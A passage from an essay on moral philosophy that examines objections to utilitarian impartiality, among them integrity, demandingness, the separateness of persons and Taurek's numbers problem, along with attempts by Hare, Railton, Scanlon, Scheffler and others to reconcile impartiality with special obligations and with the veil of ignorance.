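Venkatesh takes the objection to be that nobody who thinks like a utilitarian can really be committed to anything. He replies that any project depends on countless other people, most of them with harder jobs than a philosopher's, whose work reaches us through the global economy. He connects this dependence with our duty to rescue people, the wrong of treating them as mere instruments, and our responsibility for injustice, all of which bear on whether we may treat our own projects as indispensable. He answers the charge that impartiality alienates a person from herself by appealing to her place in a community and her similarity to other people. Much of this comes from socialist thought, although he suspects that many socialists share Williams's worry and think utilitarianism alienates people much as capitalism does.

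The reply works well against anyone who thinks a project belongs to its owner alone. George could not have become a chemist without the people who built his university and grew his food, so he can hardly treat their needs as an intrusion on his life. But dependence comes in degrees, and it seems to support stronger duties to the people we depend on most. A subsistence farmer in a remote valley has contributed almost nothing to George's career, and someone born two centuries from now will have contributed nothing. Being willing to interrupt a project for a rescue is also a much smaller commitment than being willing to abandon it whenever doing so would slightly increase total well-being.

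### A donor who keeps giving

The integrity objection is different from the complaint that utilitarianism demands too much. George's case shows the difference, because following the utilitarian's advice would bring him a salary and relieve his family. Williams regarded the apparently boundless duty to improve the world as a separate problem that had little to do with Jim, who could hardly say that the prisoners did not concern him.

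To see how demanding the theory is, suppose that Maria earns $60,000 a year and can send money to people who live on $1,000. Assume that doubling someone's income halves the good that an extra dollar does them. The first dollar Maria gives then does the recipient 60 times as much good as it would do her. After she has given away $30,000, the next dollar does 30 times as much good, and when she has only $6,000 left, it does six times as much. So many people live on $1,000 that she never runs out of recipients. The theory therefore requires her to keep giving until she lives on $1,000 herself, when another gift would harm her as much as it helped someone else. If half of every dollar were spent on delivery, she would stop at $2,000.

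In practice Maria would stop giving sooner, because she needs a home, decent clothes and some rest to keep earning the money she gives away. But she would have to justify these comforts largely by how they help her keep donating. She could justify dinner with a friend only if it kept her fit for work or gave the two of them more well-being than the money could provide elsewhere.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several replies. Some utilitarians accept that morality really is this demanding. David Brink suggests that these demands may look less threatening if moral reasons are only some of the reasons a person has, so that Maria could sometimes have good reason to do less than morality requires. This could justify her dinner, but most defenders of utilitarianism have not thought of it as a theory that people may often set aside. Others argue that we usually do the most good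 by concentrating on a few people close to us, but it is hard to believe that Maria's money would do the most good that way.

A better reply is that a less demanding rule also places burdens on other people. If Maria may keep her money, someone else has to go without medicine. So the size of her sacrifice can't refute the theory on its own. The critic has to explain why a burden Maria must impose on herself is different from one she lets a stranger bear. James Griffin's remarks about commitment, which the encyclopedia quotes, suggest an explanation. He thinks that nobody can live a full life without becoming partial to particular people and causes, and that we can't switch this partiality on and off. Maria can't stop being partial to her friends whenever she decides how much to donate. This is a strong reason to let her keep her friendships and her life's work, but it does little to justify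 keeping a second car.

### Adding up gains and losses across lives

John Rawls made famous the half of the objection that concerns the people affected, writing that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". In *Classical Utilitarianism*, an excerpt from *A Theory of Justice*, he criticized the theory's reliance on an impartial, sympathetic spectator, who feels everyone's desires as if they were his own and settles conflicts between people as one person settles conflicts between their own desires. I may sensibly accept a painful operation now for better health next year, because I am the one who will be healthier. But if I suffer the pain and you get the health, nothing makes up for my loss.

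Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, traces the idea back before Rawls to Richard Price, who asked in 1758 what difference a believer in total happiness could see between giving one being a life with more enjoyment than suffering and making many people miserable so that a greater number could be happy. Steuwer's own example is a child with a painful disability whose only treatment requires the family to move to the city, away from the child's friends and the countryside. If the child would gain 10 units of well-being from the treatment and lose 12 from the move, the parents should stay. In a second case, the disabled child would gain the 10 but a healthy brother would lose the 12. Steuwer thinks the parents may plausibly move in this case, but a utilitarian has to give the same answer in both because the totals are the same.

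Utilitarians know that humanity isn't one enormous person. Steuwer cites Richard Yetter Chappell's reply that even if each person matters separately, we still need some way to choose between them, and it could be the same method we use for choices within a single life. Imagine a doctor with one dose of a drug and two dying patients. If she saw them only as containers for well-being, she might choose between them as casually as between two banknotes. If she cares about each of them, she will be torn, and she will grieve for the one she can't save. But she can still give the dose to the patient who would gain more, and in that case she compares their gains because she cares about each patient separately.

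The critic can answer that the patient who dies still gets nothing in return. That is true, but the same would have been true of the surviving patient if the choice had gone the other way. When people's interests conflict, somebody loses without compensation whatever we do. The separateness of persons therefore undermines one argument for adding up well-being across people, namely that we already add it up within a single life, but it doesn't provide an alternative.

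### The sheriff and the innocent man

The complaint is harder to answer when the person who loses would otherwise have been safe. Smart discusses H. J. McCloskey's example of a sheriff who can prevent riots that will kill hundreds of people only by framing and executing an innocent man. A utilitarian will usually reply that the truth might come out and destroy trust in the law, but McCloskey can add that the sheriff has excellent evidence that it won't. McCloskey also argued that judging rules instead of acts doesn't avoid the problem, because an unjust system of punishment might be more useful than a just one.

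Smart admitted that a consistent utilitarian must tell the sheriff to frame the man. He objected only to McCloskey's remark that Smart was happy to say so. He thought we would rightly fear anyone who could bring himself to frame the man, and that a utilitarian might prefer people to be too squeamish to do it. But he also found the alternative unpalatable, because it leaves hundreds of people to die in pain.

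According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the innocent man could complain that the sheriff counted his interests but ignored his claims and rights, and that he would never have agreed to a moral system that allows this. The people in the path of the riot might not agree to a system that protects him at their expense, either. Someone who didn't know whether she would be the scapegoat or one of the hundreds would have a much better chance of surviving if the sheriff killed the scapegoat. But the innocent man's death isn't just bad luck, because the sheriff picks him out, lies about him and kills him. He has a claim against the sheriff not to be treated this way, while the riot's victims have their strongest complaint against the rioters.

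The case also helps to explain why Jim's is different. Whichever prisoner Jim shoots would have died anyway, and accepting the offer saves the other nineteen. The sheriff, by contrast, kills a man who was in no danger. One can therefore agree with the utilitarian about Jim, despite the horror of what he has to do, and disagree about the sheriff.

### A coin toss between one person and five

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, took the separateness of persons much further. He imagined having a supply of a drug that six people need to survive. One of them, David, needs all of it, and each of the others needs only a fifth. Taurek denied that, other things being equal, he should save the five, though most people think it obvious that he should. He argued that he could permissibly give David the drug if he liked him, and that merely liking someone couldn't cancel a real duty to save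 five lives, so there was no such duty. He added that David could keep the drug if he owned it. If we told David that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?", since no one would lose more than one life.

Taurek said that he would toss a coin, which would give all six people an even chance. Muñoz (2024) points out in *Each Counts for One* that, contrary to a common misreading, Taurek didn't think anyone was obliged to toss it. On Taurek's view, a rescuer may save either David or the five without tossing a coin. But the rescuer must save somebody if doing so requires little sacrifice, and may not save just one of the five when he could save them all.

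Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that David may keep the drug because the life at stake is his own. A stranger with the drug loses nothing either way, so he doesn't have this justification. Parfit also defended adding up suffering. Fifty headaches in one life involve more suffering than one headache, and so do fifty headaches in fifty lives. C. S. Lewis had denied the second claim because no one experiences the total. Parfit pointed out that nobody experiences a year of headaches all at once either, yet we don't conclude that the later ones add no suffering.

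Refusing to count also leads to more deaths. One person dies if the rescuer saves the five, but an average of three die if the rescuer tosses a coin. Suppose the six people could choose a policy before they knew which of them would need the large dose. Each would have a five in six chance of surviving if the rescuer always saved the larger group, but only a one in two chance with the coin. Parfit saw some merit in the argument for giving David a chance, but he thought the extra lives outweighed it.

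Taurek and Parfit each claimed that equality supported his own view. Parfit ended his article by writing, "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz argues that equality supports neither view. Saving the larger group resembles majority rule in an election, while Taurek's view resembles a rule that requires unanimity, so that every voter has a veto. Both rules ignore who the voters are and give every voter equal power.

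Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon offered another argument for saving the greater number. If we can save either Al or Bob, we have a tie. If Cait then joins Bob and we still call it a tie, her life seems to have made no difference. Muñoz answers that voters can be equal without each having the power to break a tie, as when a motion needs a two-thirds majority. Kamm also argued that saving Bob and Cait is better than saving Bob alone, and that saving Bob is exactly as good as saving Al, so saving Bob and Cait must be better than saving Al. The second premise is the principle of impartiality that gave everyone equal weight in Harsanyi's theorem, and Taurek can reject it. He can say that neither man's life is worth more than the other's but that they aren't interchangeable, so saving Bob and Cait need not be better than saving Al.

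This makes Taurek's view coherent in a single choice, but *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that the view leads to inconsistency across several choices. For example, a rescuer might give up Bob and Cait to save Al, and then, when his plans change, give up Al to save Bob alone. Each switch looks permissible by itself, yet he ends up leaving Cait to die for nothing. Muñoz doubts that anyone can refute Taurek from premises he would have to accept, but calls his view "extreme, bordering on incredible", which seems fair.

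A more moderate critic lets numbers count when the harms are similar but not when they are very different, so that no number of mild headaches could outweigh a death. Steuwer defends limits on adding like this. Parfit explained why such limits are hard to justify. If a thousand days of minor pain would be worse for one person than a single day of agony, it is hard to deny that they are also a worse outcome when a thousand people have one day each. But he allowed that we might still have to help the person in agony, if the urgency of someone's claim doesn't always match the badness of the outcome. Critics who want to save one life rather than cure any number of headaches should probably argue this way rather than deny that the harms of the headaches add up.

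### Which theories the objections reach

Taurek's argument is a problem for anyone who thinks we should save the larger group, including opponents of utilitarianism such as Kamm and Scanlon. The integrity objection also applies beyond utilitarianism. Kant's followers too expect a person to put moral principle ahead of her deepest projects when the two conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Williams thought they were open to the objection to some degree, though others disagree.

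The cases of the donor and the sheriff are mainly problems for theories that require us to maximize the good. Kant's duty to help others doesn't require a person to do everything she can, so Maria may keep some of her income, although it is unclear how much. His ban on using people merely as means protects the innocent man. Utilitarians who require only that people do enough good can also let Maria stop sooner, but they still have to permit the sheriff to frame the innocent man. Paul Hurley, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses, thinks that consequentialists misunderstand impartiality when they ask which outcome is best from no particular person's point of view. He thinks we should ask what each person can claim from each other person. On that view, respecting the innocent man's claim against the sheriff is part of treating everyone as equals.

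Objections to adding up different people's gains don't give a mother any special reason to put her own child first. In the earlier choice between 10 units for her child and 8 for each of two strangers, someone who compares people's claims one at a time and always helps whoever has the most to gain would tell her to help her child. But he would also tell her to give 10 to a stranger rather than 8 to each of two children of her own.

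## Attempts to combine equal concern with special attachments

Hardly any utilitarian wants parents to treat their own children like strangers, and nearly all partialists think that strangers matter too. Many philosophers have therefore looked for a theory that makes room for both equal concern and special attachments, though every attempt gives something up. Some keep the utilitarian standard and argue that people usually meet it best by loving a few people in particular. Others use equal concern to choose moral rules but not to make daily choices, and still others build partiality into the theory itself.

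### Thinking at two levels

In *Moral Thinking*, Hare distinguished two levels of moral thought. At the intuitive level, people follow simple, learned principles, such as keeping promises and looking after their children, and feel guilty when they break them. At the critical level, they give everyone's preferences equal weight and ask which principles would be best for people to hold. Hare imagined an archangel that could always think critically because it had "superhuman knowledge and no human weaknesses" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Since the rest of us lack time and information and tend to make excuses for ourselves, he thought we should mostly live by our intuitive principles, and think critically when we choose those principles or when they conflict.

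*The Special Obligations Objection*, another chapter of the online textbook on utilitarianism, explains why critical thinking would favour special care for one's own children. Children need adults who are devoted to them, and adults without close relationships tend to become unhappy and do less good for anybody. The chapter also describes Robert Goodin's idea that special obligations are general duties which we have shared out. Everyone has reason to want every child to be looked after, and making particular adults responsible for each child works better than having everyone meddle in other people's families. This explains why we can't ignore orphans and refugees, since nobody is carrying out the general duty towards them.

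But Hare's utilitarian still has to judge what a loving parent does. Suppose a mother can save either her own child or five others. According to the chapter, saving the five is the right act, but she should love her child in a way that will probably lead her to save him instead. Parfit called such acts blameless wrongdoing, because they are wrong but come from motives it is good to have. This is consistent, since any good habit can sometimes lead to a wrong act. Still, the mother would have to believe that she did wrong and that she was right to be the kind of person who would do it. Few parents who had saved their child would accept that they did wrong.

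### Juan's extra trip

Railton's (1984) *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* develops the best-known defence of this kind by comparing two husbands. When a friend praises John's devotion to his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help each other when they are well placed to do so, and that he knows Anne's needs better than anyone. Anne might be hurt to hear this. Juan, praised in the same way, says that he loves Linda and that doing things for her means a lot to him. When the friend then asks about needier people, Juan adds that the world is better when people can have marriages like his, and that he knows he can't always put his family first.

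Railton calls someone like Juan a sophisticated consequentialist. Juan is committed to living in the way that does the most good, but not to making decisions by calculating what that is. He acts for Linda's sake, though he would live differently if he thought his way of life was morally indefensible. Railton compares him to a tennis player whose obsession with winning spoils his game. The player learns to love tennis for its own sake and begins to play better. He would have given up this approach if his game had got worse, but his love of tennis is real.

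In Railton's example, Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities, and they normally see each other every other week. One week she sounds depressed, and he decides to make an extra trip. The fare would have paid for Oxfam to dig a well in a village suffering from drought, and Railton supposes that this would have done more good, even after counting Linda's unhappiness and any harm to the marriage. Railton says Juan acts wrongly. But Juan may still have the best character available to him, because if he were able to stay at home and donate the fare, he would be less devoted to Linda and might become cynical and self-centred.

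Whether this defence succeeds depends on the facts. Suppose Juan does 1,000 units of good over his lifetime and passes up twenty chances like the well, each of which would have added 5. A less devoted Juan would take those chances and gain 100 units. If he also did 200 units less good in the rest of his life, his total would be 900, and Juan should stay as he is. If he did only 50 units less, his total would be 1,050, and Juan should try to love Linda a little less. Railton points out that the facts also depend on politics, because private people rarely need to disrupt their lives to provide disaster relief where governments pay for it.

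In *Indirect consequentialism, friendship, and the problem of alienation*, Cocking and Oakley (1995) argue that the problem lies in the conditions under which a consequentialist would continue a friendship, and not only in his motives, where Railton looks for it. Railton had answered a similar worry by saying that most commitments are conditional. People leave marriages that make them miserable, and we don't conclude that they never loved each other. This is a good reply as far as it goes, but the nature of the condition matters. Linda could happily accept that Juan would leave her if she became a torturer, but she might find it much harder to accept that he would leave if the marriage, through no fault of hers, came to do slightly less good than some other use of his time.

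Railton also accepts that consequentialism could require people to stop believing it. He imagines a demon who punishes humanity whenever people fail to think like Kantians. Consequentialists would then have good reason to convert, but he thinks their theory would still be true, because what makes an act right is a separate question from what people should believe. Smith, in *Consequentialism and the Nearest and Dearest Objection*, thinks the objection about loved ones is best understood as the related worry that if many people try to maximize everyone's good, they may give up the projects that make their lives worth living, and everybody will be worse off. Hare and Railton can answer that their theory would then tell people not to try. This answer keeps the theory from being self-defeating, but it means that most people should seldom apply the theory's standard.

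### Helping where we know most

Jackson (1991), in *Decision-theoretic consequentialism and the nearest and dearest objection*, argued that a consequentialist who thinks clearly about consequences would still often favour family and friends. On his view, what a person ought to do depends on the expected value of her options, given what she believes. We can predict how our acts will affect people we know well much better than how they will affect strangers, so we will usually do more good by concentrating on a small group.

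For example, suppose a mother with a free afternoon knows that her son is afraid of tomorrow's swimming test. She is 90% sure she can do him 10 units of good by practising with him. A boy across town might gain 15 from her help, but she has never met him and thinks she has only a 40% chance of finding out what he needs. The expected value of helping her son is 9, and that of helping the other boy is 6. So she should stay with her son, even though she counts the two boys equally.

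Brian Weatherson (2003), in *Consequentialisms*, called Jackson's claims about efficiency "bold", and they become much less plausible when a distant stranger can be helped cheaply. Suppose the mother could spend $100 on a swimming coach, again with a 90% chance of giving her son 10 units, or send the money to a clinic abroad. She doesn't need to know the child her gift would help, because the nurse at the clinic does. If she thinks the gift has a one in ten chance of saving the child's life, which would be worth 10,000 units, its expected value is 1,000, compared with 9 for the coach. She could justify hiring the coach only if she thought the chance of saving a life was below 9 in 10,000.

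Jackson's argument therefore works better for time and affection than for money. A charity can't comfort her son before his test, but it can buy medicine in a country she has never visited. Even where the argument works, it makes the priority of family depend on ignorance. Smith tests this with a man called Bloggs, who has $100 to give either to his child or to a stranger. Bloggs believes the stranger would gain slightly more and nothing else would differ, but he gives the money to his child. His knowledge of his child can't justify the choice, since he already believes the stranger would gain more. Jackson would have to say he ought to have given the money to the stranger.

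### One thought too many

In *Persons, Character and Morality* (1976), Bernard Williams discussed a man who can rescue only one of several people in equal danger, one of whom is his wife. Most moral theories allow him to save her. But Williams said that if the man is moved both by the thought that she is his wife and by the thought that it is permissible to save one's wife in such situations, he has had "one thought too many", and that his wife might have hoped the first thought would be enough.

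She could be complaining about what went through his mind. Utilitarians can agree, since neither Hare nor Railton would recommend that a husband stop to check his principles while his wife is drowning. Jackson could add that the man has beliefs about the danger even if he dives in without reviewing them. According to Heydari Fard (2018), in *Decision-Theoretic Consequentialism and the Desire-Luck Problem*, Jackson described spontaneous action as "action without conscious reviewing of belief". But Jackson also thought that a person's desires ought to rank outcomes as consequentialism ranks them. If her life and a stranger's would be equally good, her husband ought to want the stranger's rescue as much as hers. If he wants hers more, he fails to satisfy Jackson's ideal, even if he dives in without thinking.

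Or she could be complaining about the theory's reason for saving her, whatever he was thinking. Chappell's *The Alienation Objection* (2023) adapts an example from Michael Stocker. You visit a friend in hospital, and when he thanks you, you explain that the soup kitchen was fully staffed, so you calculated that you could do more good at the hospital. A tactful utilitarian wouldn't say this or even think it. But if this is what justifies the visit according to her theory, then either the utilitarian visits for the wrong reason or the theory is mistaken about the right one. Stocker called this gap between a person's theory and her motives "moral schizophrenia".

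Chappell replies that when utilitarians talk about overall well-being, they are summarizing a long list of concerns for particular people. So they can say that the reason to visit your friend is that it would cheer him up, which is what a good friend would say. If you could help somebody else more, you would have a stronger reason to help that person. This is a convincing answer to the charge that utilitarians care about a sum rather than about people.

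On Chappell's account, the drowning wife's life gives her husband a reason to save her, but the stranger's life gives him an equally strong reason to save the stranger. If two strangers were clinging to the same piece of wood, and nothing else were at stake, he would have most reason to save them instead of her. She wanted it to matter in itself that she was his wife. Chappell can't say that it does, though he can say that she matters as much as anyone could, and that people often act better when they feel more strongly about their spouses.

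### Rules that let people favour their own

Rule consequentialism can allow parents to favour their own children. Hooker, who defends the best-known version, asks which code of rules would have the best results if nearly everyone accepted it, counting the burden of teaching it. In the earlier example, a mother could give her child 10 units or two strangers 8 each. One code might tell parents to produce the greatest total benefit, while another lets them put their children first unless strangers need help far more. The impartial code would produce 6 more units on this occasion. But people would follow it only if they loved their children less, and the children would probably lose more from that than strangers would gain. If so, the more partial code is better, and the mother who follows it acts rightly.

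The drawback is that an act can be right even when the agent knows that another would do more good. Railton thinks this is fatal, because rules that would work well if everyone accepted them might be disastrous when few people do. He says that following them "though the heavens fall" is no more plausible than doing justice whatever the consequences. Hooker's code includes a rule that people must prevent disasters, even by breaking other rules, which covers the worst cases. In milder ones, a utilitarian will ask why anyone who wants good results should stick to a rule that produces worse ones. Hooker answers that he argues for the theory from its fit with our considered judgments, not from a duty to maximize the good. That makes his position consistent, but he can no longer rely on the simple idea that makes utilitarianism attractive, which is that it can't be wrong to do the most good.

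It is also uncertain how much partiality an impartial test would permit. Weatherson considered a theory on which one world is better than another if we would prefer to be in it without knowing who we would be. He thought we would prefer a world in which parents give special attention to their own children. But the philosopher Jamie Dreier asked him to imagine a hundred parents on a beach and a hundred children in the water. If all the parents go for their own child, 98 children will survive, but 99 will survive if the parents go for whichever child is in most danger. Someone who might be the extra child, or that child's parent, would have a strong reason to choose the second arrangement. Dreier pointed out that we might ideally want parents who are disposed to save their own children but act against that disposition in this case. Parental love can therefore pass an impartial test that still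 requires parents to overcome it when doing so would save one more child.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, set out in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), also justifies partiality by an impartial test, but it doesn't add up benefits. On his view, an act is wrong if any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject would forbid it. We test a principle by comparing the objections that individuals could make to it. A mother could object to a principle that made her drop her child's interests whenever strangers would gain more in total, because it would leave no room for her relationship with him. Each of the two strangers could object to a principle that lets her favour her child, but only on the basis of their own loss of 8 units. They can't combine their losses into an objection worth 16. If a stranger were dying and she could save him with little sacrifice, his objection would be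 much stronger than hers, and Scanlon thinks that she would have to help.

Contractualists treat people as equals by letting anyone object to a principle and giving no objection extra weight because of who makes it. Scanlon can also give the drowning wife a better answer than utilitarians can. Her husband's reason for saving her is that he loves her, and the principle explains only why saving her doesn't wrong the stranger. But Scanlon has to give up the idea that many small benefits can together outweigh a larger one, which most governments rely on when they set budgets. His theory also depends heavily on what "reasonably" means. If we say that a mother may reasonably insist on putting her child first, we need to explain why that relationship matters so much, and partialists will think that this explanation already provides most of the justification.

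### A limited permission

Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, accepted an impartial ranking of outcomes but denied that people must always bring about the best one. His main reason was Williams's integrity objection. He proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which lets people give their own interests *M* times as much weight as other people's. They may then refuse to produce the best outcome unless the resulting loss to the world would be more than *M* times the sacrifice they would have to make to prevent it. He rejected the alternative of a protected zone, such as half of each person's time, in which people could do as they liked, because it would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist.

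Suppose a mother can give either 10 units to her child or 8 units to each of ten strangers, and that her child's loss counts as her own sacrifice. Helping the strangers would produce 80 units instead of 10, an impartial gain of 70. Scheffler's rule requires her to help them if 70 is more than 10*M*, which means if *M* is below 7. Otherwise she may choose. With only two strangers, the gain would be 6, so she could put her child first even if *M* were 1.

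In a later essay, Scheffler restated the rule so that it compares the agent's sacrifice with what other people lose. If the child isn't one of these "others", the ten strangers lose 80 and the cut-off becomes 8. With two strangers, the cut-off becomes 1.6, the same figure simple weights gave in the original example. Scheffler called the mathematical precision "wholly artificial", and no one could measure the multiplier.

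Any particular multiplier looks arbitrary, and *The Special Obligations Objection* concludes from this that equal weight is the only tenable view. That doesn't seem to follow. There is no exact number of minutes after which a guest is rudely late, but an hour is too long and a minute isn't. Uncertainty about the right multiplier is no reason to think it must be 1.

A partialist may instead object that Scheffler only permits the mother to favour her child. She may also pass him over whenever strangers would gain more. Scheffler suggested adding that people can't neglect voluntary commitments simply for their own convenience. The mother would then do wrong if she left her child hungry in order to go to a concert, but not if she did it to feed two other children. Many parents would think she wronged her child in both cases.

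Shelly Kagan raised a more serious problem. Most people think we don't have to spend $10,000 to save a stranger's life. To permit us to keep the money, *M* must be large enough for our loss of $10,000 to outweigh the stranger's death. But then it seems that I may also kill my rich uncle to inherit $10,000, because the rule depends on the sizes of the losses and not on who causes them. Scheffler replied that giving up the inheritance is hardly a sacrifice, because killing an uncle usually brings horror, guilt and the risk of prison. That is true of most nephews, but less true of one who feels no guilt and expects to get away with it. Scheffler therefore also explored grounds for forbidding people to harm others in pursuit of their own ends when this doesn't produce the best outcome. Such a ban would rule out killing the uncle for his money. But a sheriff could still frame an innocent man to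 stop a riot, because Scheffler's theory always permits people to bring about the best outcome.

### Rankings that differ from person to person

Agent-relative consequentialists keep the rule that people should bring about the best outcome available, but they let the ranking of outcomes depend on who is acting. Suppose that in each parent's ranking, their own child's well-being counts twice. For the mother in the original example, helping her child is worth 20 and helping the two strangers is worth 16, so she ought to help her child. For the father of one of the strangers, helping the two of them is worth 24 and helping her child is worth 10, so he ought to help the two. On this view, Bloggs was right to give the $100 to his child. Scheffler's prerogative only permits the mother to put her child first, whereas this theory requires it.

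Such a ranking can also include limits on what people may do to others. A utilitarian has to prefer one murder of her own to five by other people, but an agent-relative consequentialist may rank a murder she commits as ten times worse than one by somebody else, so her one murder is worse than their five. Portmore argues in *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* that a consequentialist framework accommodates such prohibitions better than the usual view, on which they are fixed limits on how people may pursue their goals. With a multiplier of ten, she would still have to commit a murder to prevent eleven others. But someone who objects to that can raise the multiplier, or rank every outcome in which she commits a murder below every outcome in which she doesn't.

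The main objection is that almost any moral theory can be made consequentialist in this way. We note which acts the theory forbids in each situation, then rank the outcomes of those acts below the rest for the person acting. Even a rule against stepping on cracks in the pavement could become consequentialist, so calling a theory consequentialist tells us very little about it. Chris Bertram similarly suspected that Weatherson's theory might only be fitting ordinary moral prohibitions into a system that looks consequentialist. Pettit avoids the problem by counting a theory as consequentialist only if it ranks options from a neutral perspective.

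An agent-relative theory can still be informative if it explains each person's ranking. But if the mother should rank her child's good higher because he is her child, then the relationship justifies the ranking, and the theory needs one of the partialist accounts of why relationships matter. The theory also gives up the shared aim that utilitarianism offers. When the mother and the strangers' father want the same hospital bed for their children, each ought to try to get it, and no common ranking settles who should have it.

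## Whether ignorance of who you are is a neutral starting point

When a mother and another child's father each want the last hospital bed for their own child, they have reasons to rank the outcomes differently. Someone who didn't know which parent she was would have no side to take, which is much of the appeal of the veil of ignorance. Harsanyi argued that if she also had an equal chance of being anyone affected, she would choose as a utilitarian does. Critics object that this makes utilitarianism depend on an uninformed prior, a set of probabilities adopted before seeing any evidence, usually by treating every possibility as equally likely. The mother, however, does have evidence, because she knows which child is hers.

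### Ignoring what you know

In ordinary decisions, it is a mistake to go back to the prior probability once the evidence is in. If one patient in a hundred has an infection and a reliable test shows that a particular patient has it, a doctor who still treats him as having a 1% chance of infection is being careless, not neutral. Critics think a choice behind the veil makes the same mistake. Policy P, from the earlier example, gives two people 9 units each and a third person 0. It is worth 6 units to someone with an equal chance of being any of them, but nothing to the third person, who knows who she is.

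The economist Bryan Caplan made this objection on Econlib in 2014. He agreed that people who didn't know obvious facts about themselves would want different things, but saw no reason to think those wants were morally better than wants that fit the world as it is. He wrote that an agreement you actually made has some moral force, but one you would have made if you hadn't known such facts has none.

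One reader replied that Caplan had taken for granted that real agreements are binding. A man who breaks a contract can say he never agreed that contracts should be enforced. But anyone who didn't yet know which side of a contract she would be on would want a rule that people keep them, so perhaps the veil explains why promises bind. This explains well why the rule suits people in general, but less well why it binds a debtor who knows which side he is on and would rather not pay.

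In the old method of sharing a cake, one child cuts and the other chooses. The child who cuts doesn't know which slice she will get, so even a selfish child cuts evenly. People who buy insurance before they know who will fall ill are in a similar position. They are actually ignorant of how they will fare, so they don't have to ignore any evidence. A rich adult deciding whether to support foreign aid already knows she is rich. She would have to set that knowledge aside, and she can fairly ask why she should.

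A more radical objection is that the imagined choice makes no sense, since nobody could have been anyone else. A particular body and upbringing made me who I am, and no earlier self was waiting to receive a life. Asked what I would want if I might turn out to be a medieval serf, I can answer that I couldn't be one. It doesn't help to put the question to a spirit with no body or history, because such a spirit isn't a person who could be persuaded.

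Steuwer describes a version of the veil that avoids this difficulty, in which a drug temporarily blocks a woman's access to her memories and character but leaves her able to reason. She is a particular person, so she can sensibly wonder who she is until the drug wears off and she finds out. This version is coherent, but it excludes some beings that universal utilitarianism counts. The woman knows that she is alive and can follow an argument, so she can't suppose that she might be a hen, a newborn baby or someone who will be born in three hundred years.

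### Covering the name on the exam paper

Defenders of the veil can reply that its equal chances are a way of giving everyone's interests the same weight, not a description of anybody's beliefs, so the complaint about wasted evidence doesn't apply. An examiner covers the names on papers because they might sway her and have nothing to do with the quality of the answers, not because she thinks every student is equally likely to have written each one. Harsanyi's own illustration was a wealthy capitalist who prefers capitalism to socialism. Her preference isn't a moral judgment if she holds it only because capitalism makes her rich, but it may be one if she would still hold it without knowing her place in society.

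That seems right as a defence against the charge of bad reasoning about probability. But the examiner covers the names because she already knows that only the answers should affect the mark. The mother thinks being this child's parent is more like an answer than a name. Caplan anticipated the reply and objected that we have to identify the morally objectionable influences before we can use the veil to remove them. An egalitarian will count inequality among them and a libertarian will count forced equality, and the veil can't settle who is right. Caplan admitted that slavery is hard to defend from behind the veil but thought this proved little, because almost every moral theory condemns slavery.

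Ignorance alone doesn't rule out slavery. Suppose a man believes that slaves ought to obey their masters, and would believe it whether he was a slave or a master. He can still vote for slavery from behind the veil of ignorance. To stop him, we have to take away his moral convictions as well as his knowledge of who he is, and make him choose out of self-interest. This may be a sensible way to set up the exercise, but it is a further moral decision that we make before the exercise begins.

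A self-interested chooser behind the veil also treats harms that other people will suffer as risks to herself. Imagine a society of 1,000 people that enslaves one of them so that the rest can live in luxury. She might rationally accept a one in a thousand chance of slavery for the luxury, much as climbers accept a small chance of death. But in the society she has chosen, somebody is certain to be a slave. Thomas Nagel raised this objection, and Steuwer thinks it defeats any attempt to justify moral principles by a self-interested choice behind the veil.

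Steuwer leaves room for a more modest use of the veil of ignorance, which he finds in Ronald Dworkin's work. Dworkin argued separately that governments should treat all citizens with equal concern. To help work out what that requires, he asked what insurance people would buy if they didn't know their own risk of disability. A utilitarian can use the veil in the same way. If she already believes that everyone counts equally, imagining that she might be any of the people affected is a good way to notice whose interests she has overlooked.

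### Who is on the list

Some defenders of equal chances go further and think that a person who knew nothing about herself would be irrational to consider any identity more likely than another. They are applying the principle of indifference, associated with the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. If you have no reason to favour any of *n* possibilities, you should give each a probability of 1/*n*.

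The principle works well for dice, but in other cases the answer depends on how we list the possibilities. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen gave the example of a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to 2 centimetres. How likely is it that the next cube will have a side shorter than 1 centimetre? If every length is equally likely, the answer is one half. But the cubes have volumes of up to 8 cubic centimetres, and a cube with a side shorter than 1 centimetre has a volume of less than 1 cubic centimetre. If every volume is equally likely, the answer is one eighth. Knowing nothing about the cube doesn't tell us which calculation to use.

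Even though people come in separate units and so may seem easier to list than lengths, the chooser behind the veil could list social classes instead. If 60% of people are upper class, 20% middle class and 20% lower class, she has a 60% chance of being upper class when she is equally likely to be each person, but a one in three chance when she is equally likely to be in each class. Utilitarians are surely right to list people, but their reason, that people matter rather than classes, is a moral one.

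People disagree more about who else belongs on the list of those you might have been. One of Caplan's readers asked whether you might have been born in another country, in another century or as another species, and thought the answer settles most of the interesting questions in advance. For example, suppose a policy gives ten people 10 units of well-being each and takes 1 unit from each of 990 hens. It raises total well-being if only the people count, but lowers it if the hens count too.

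| Who the chooser might be | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Any of the 10 people | 100 / 10 | +10 |
| Any of the 1,000 people and hens | (100 − 990) / 1,000 | −0.89 |
| Any of the 1,000, but each hen is one twentieth as likely as each person | (100 − 49.5) / 59.5 | +0.85 |

She should support the policy if she can't be a hen and oppose it if she is as likely to be any given hen as any given person. The answer changes when a hen's weight passes about one tenth of a person's. Not knowing who she is differs from knowing that she might be a hen, so her ignorance gives her no way to choose a weight.

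A universal utilitarian can answer that the units already allow for any difference in how much a hen can feel, so giving hens a weight of one twentieth treats the same amount of suffering as less important because a hen has it. By her count, the hens count in full and the policy does 890 units more harm than good. But she puts the hens on the list because she believes that every sentient being's well-being matters equally, so she can't use the list to show that it does.

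### People who might never exist

The list matters again when a choice affects how many people there will be. Suppose world A has 10 people, each with a well-being of 100, and world B has 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 2. A life at 0 is neither good nor bad for the person who lives it, so lives in B are only just worth living.

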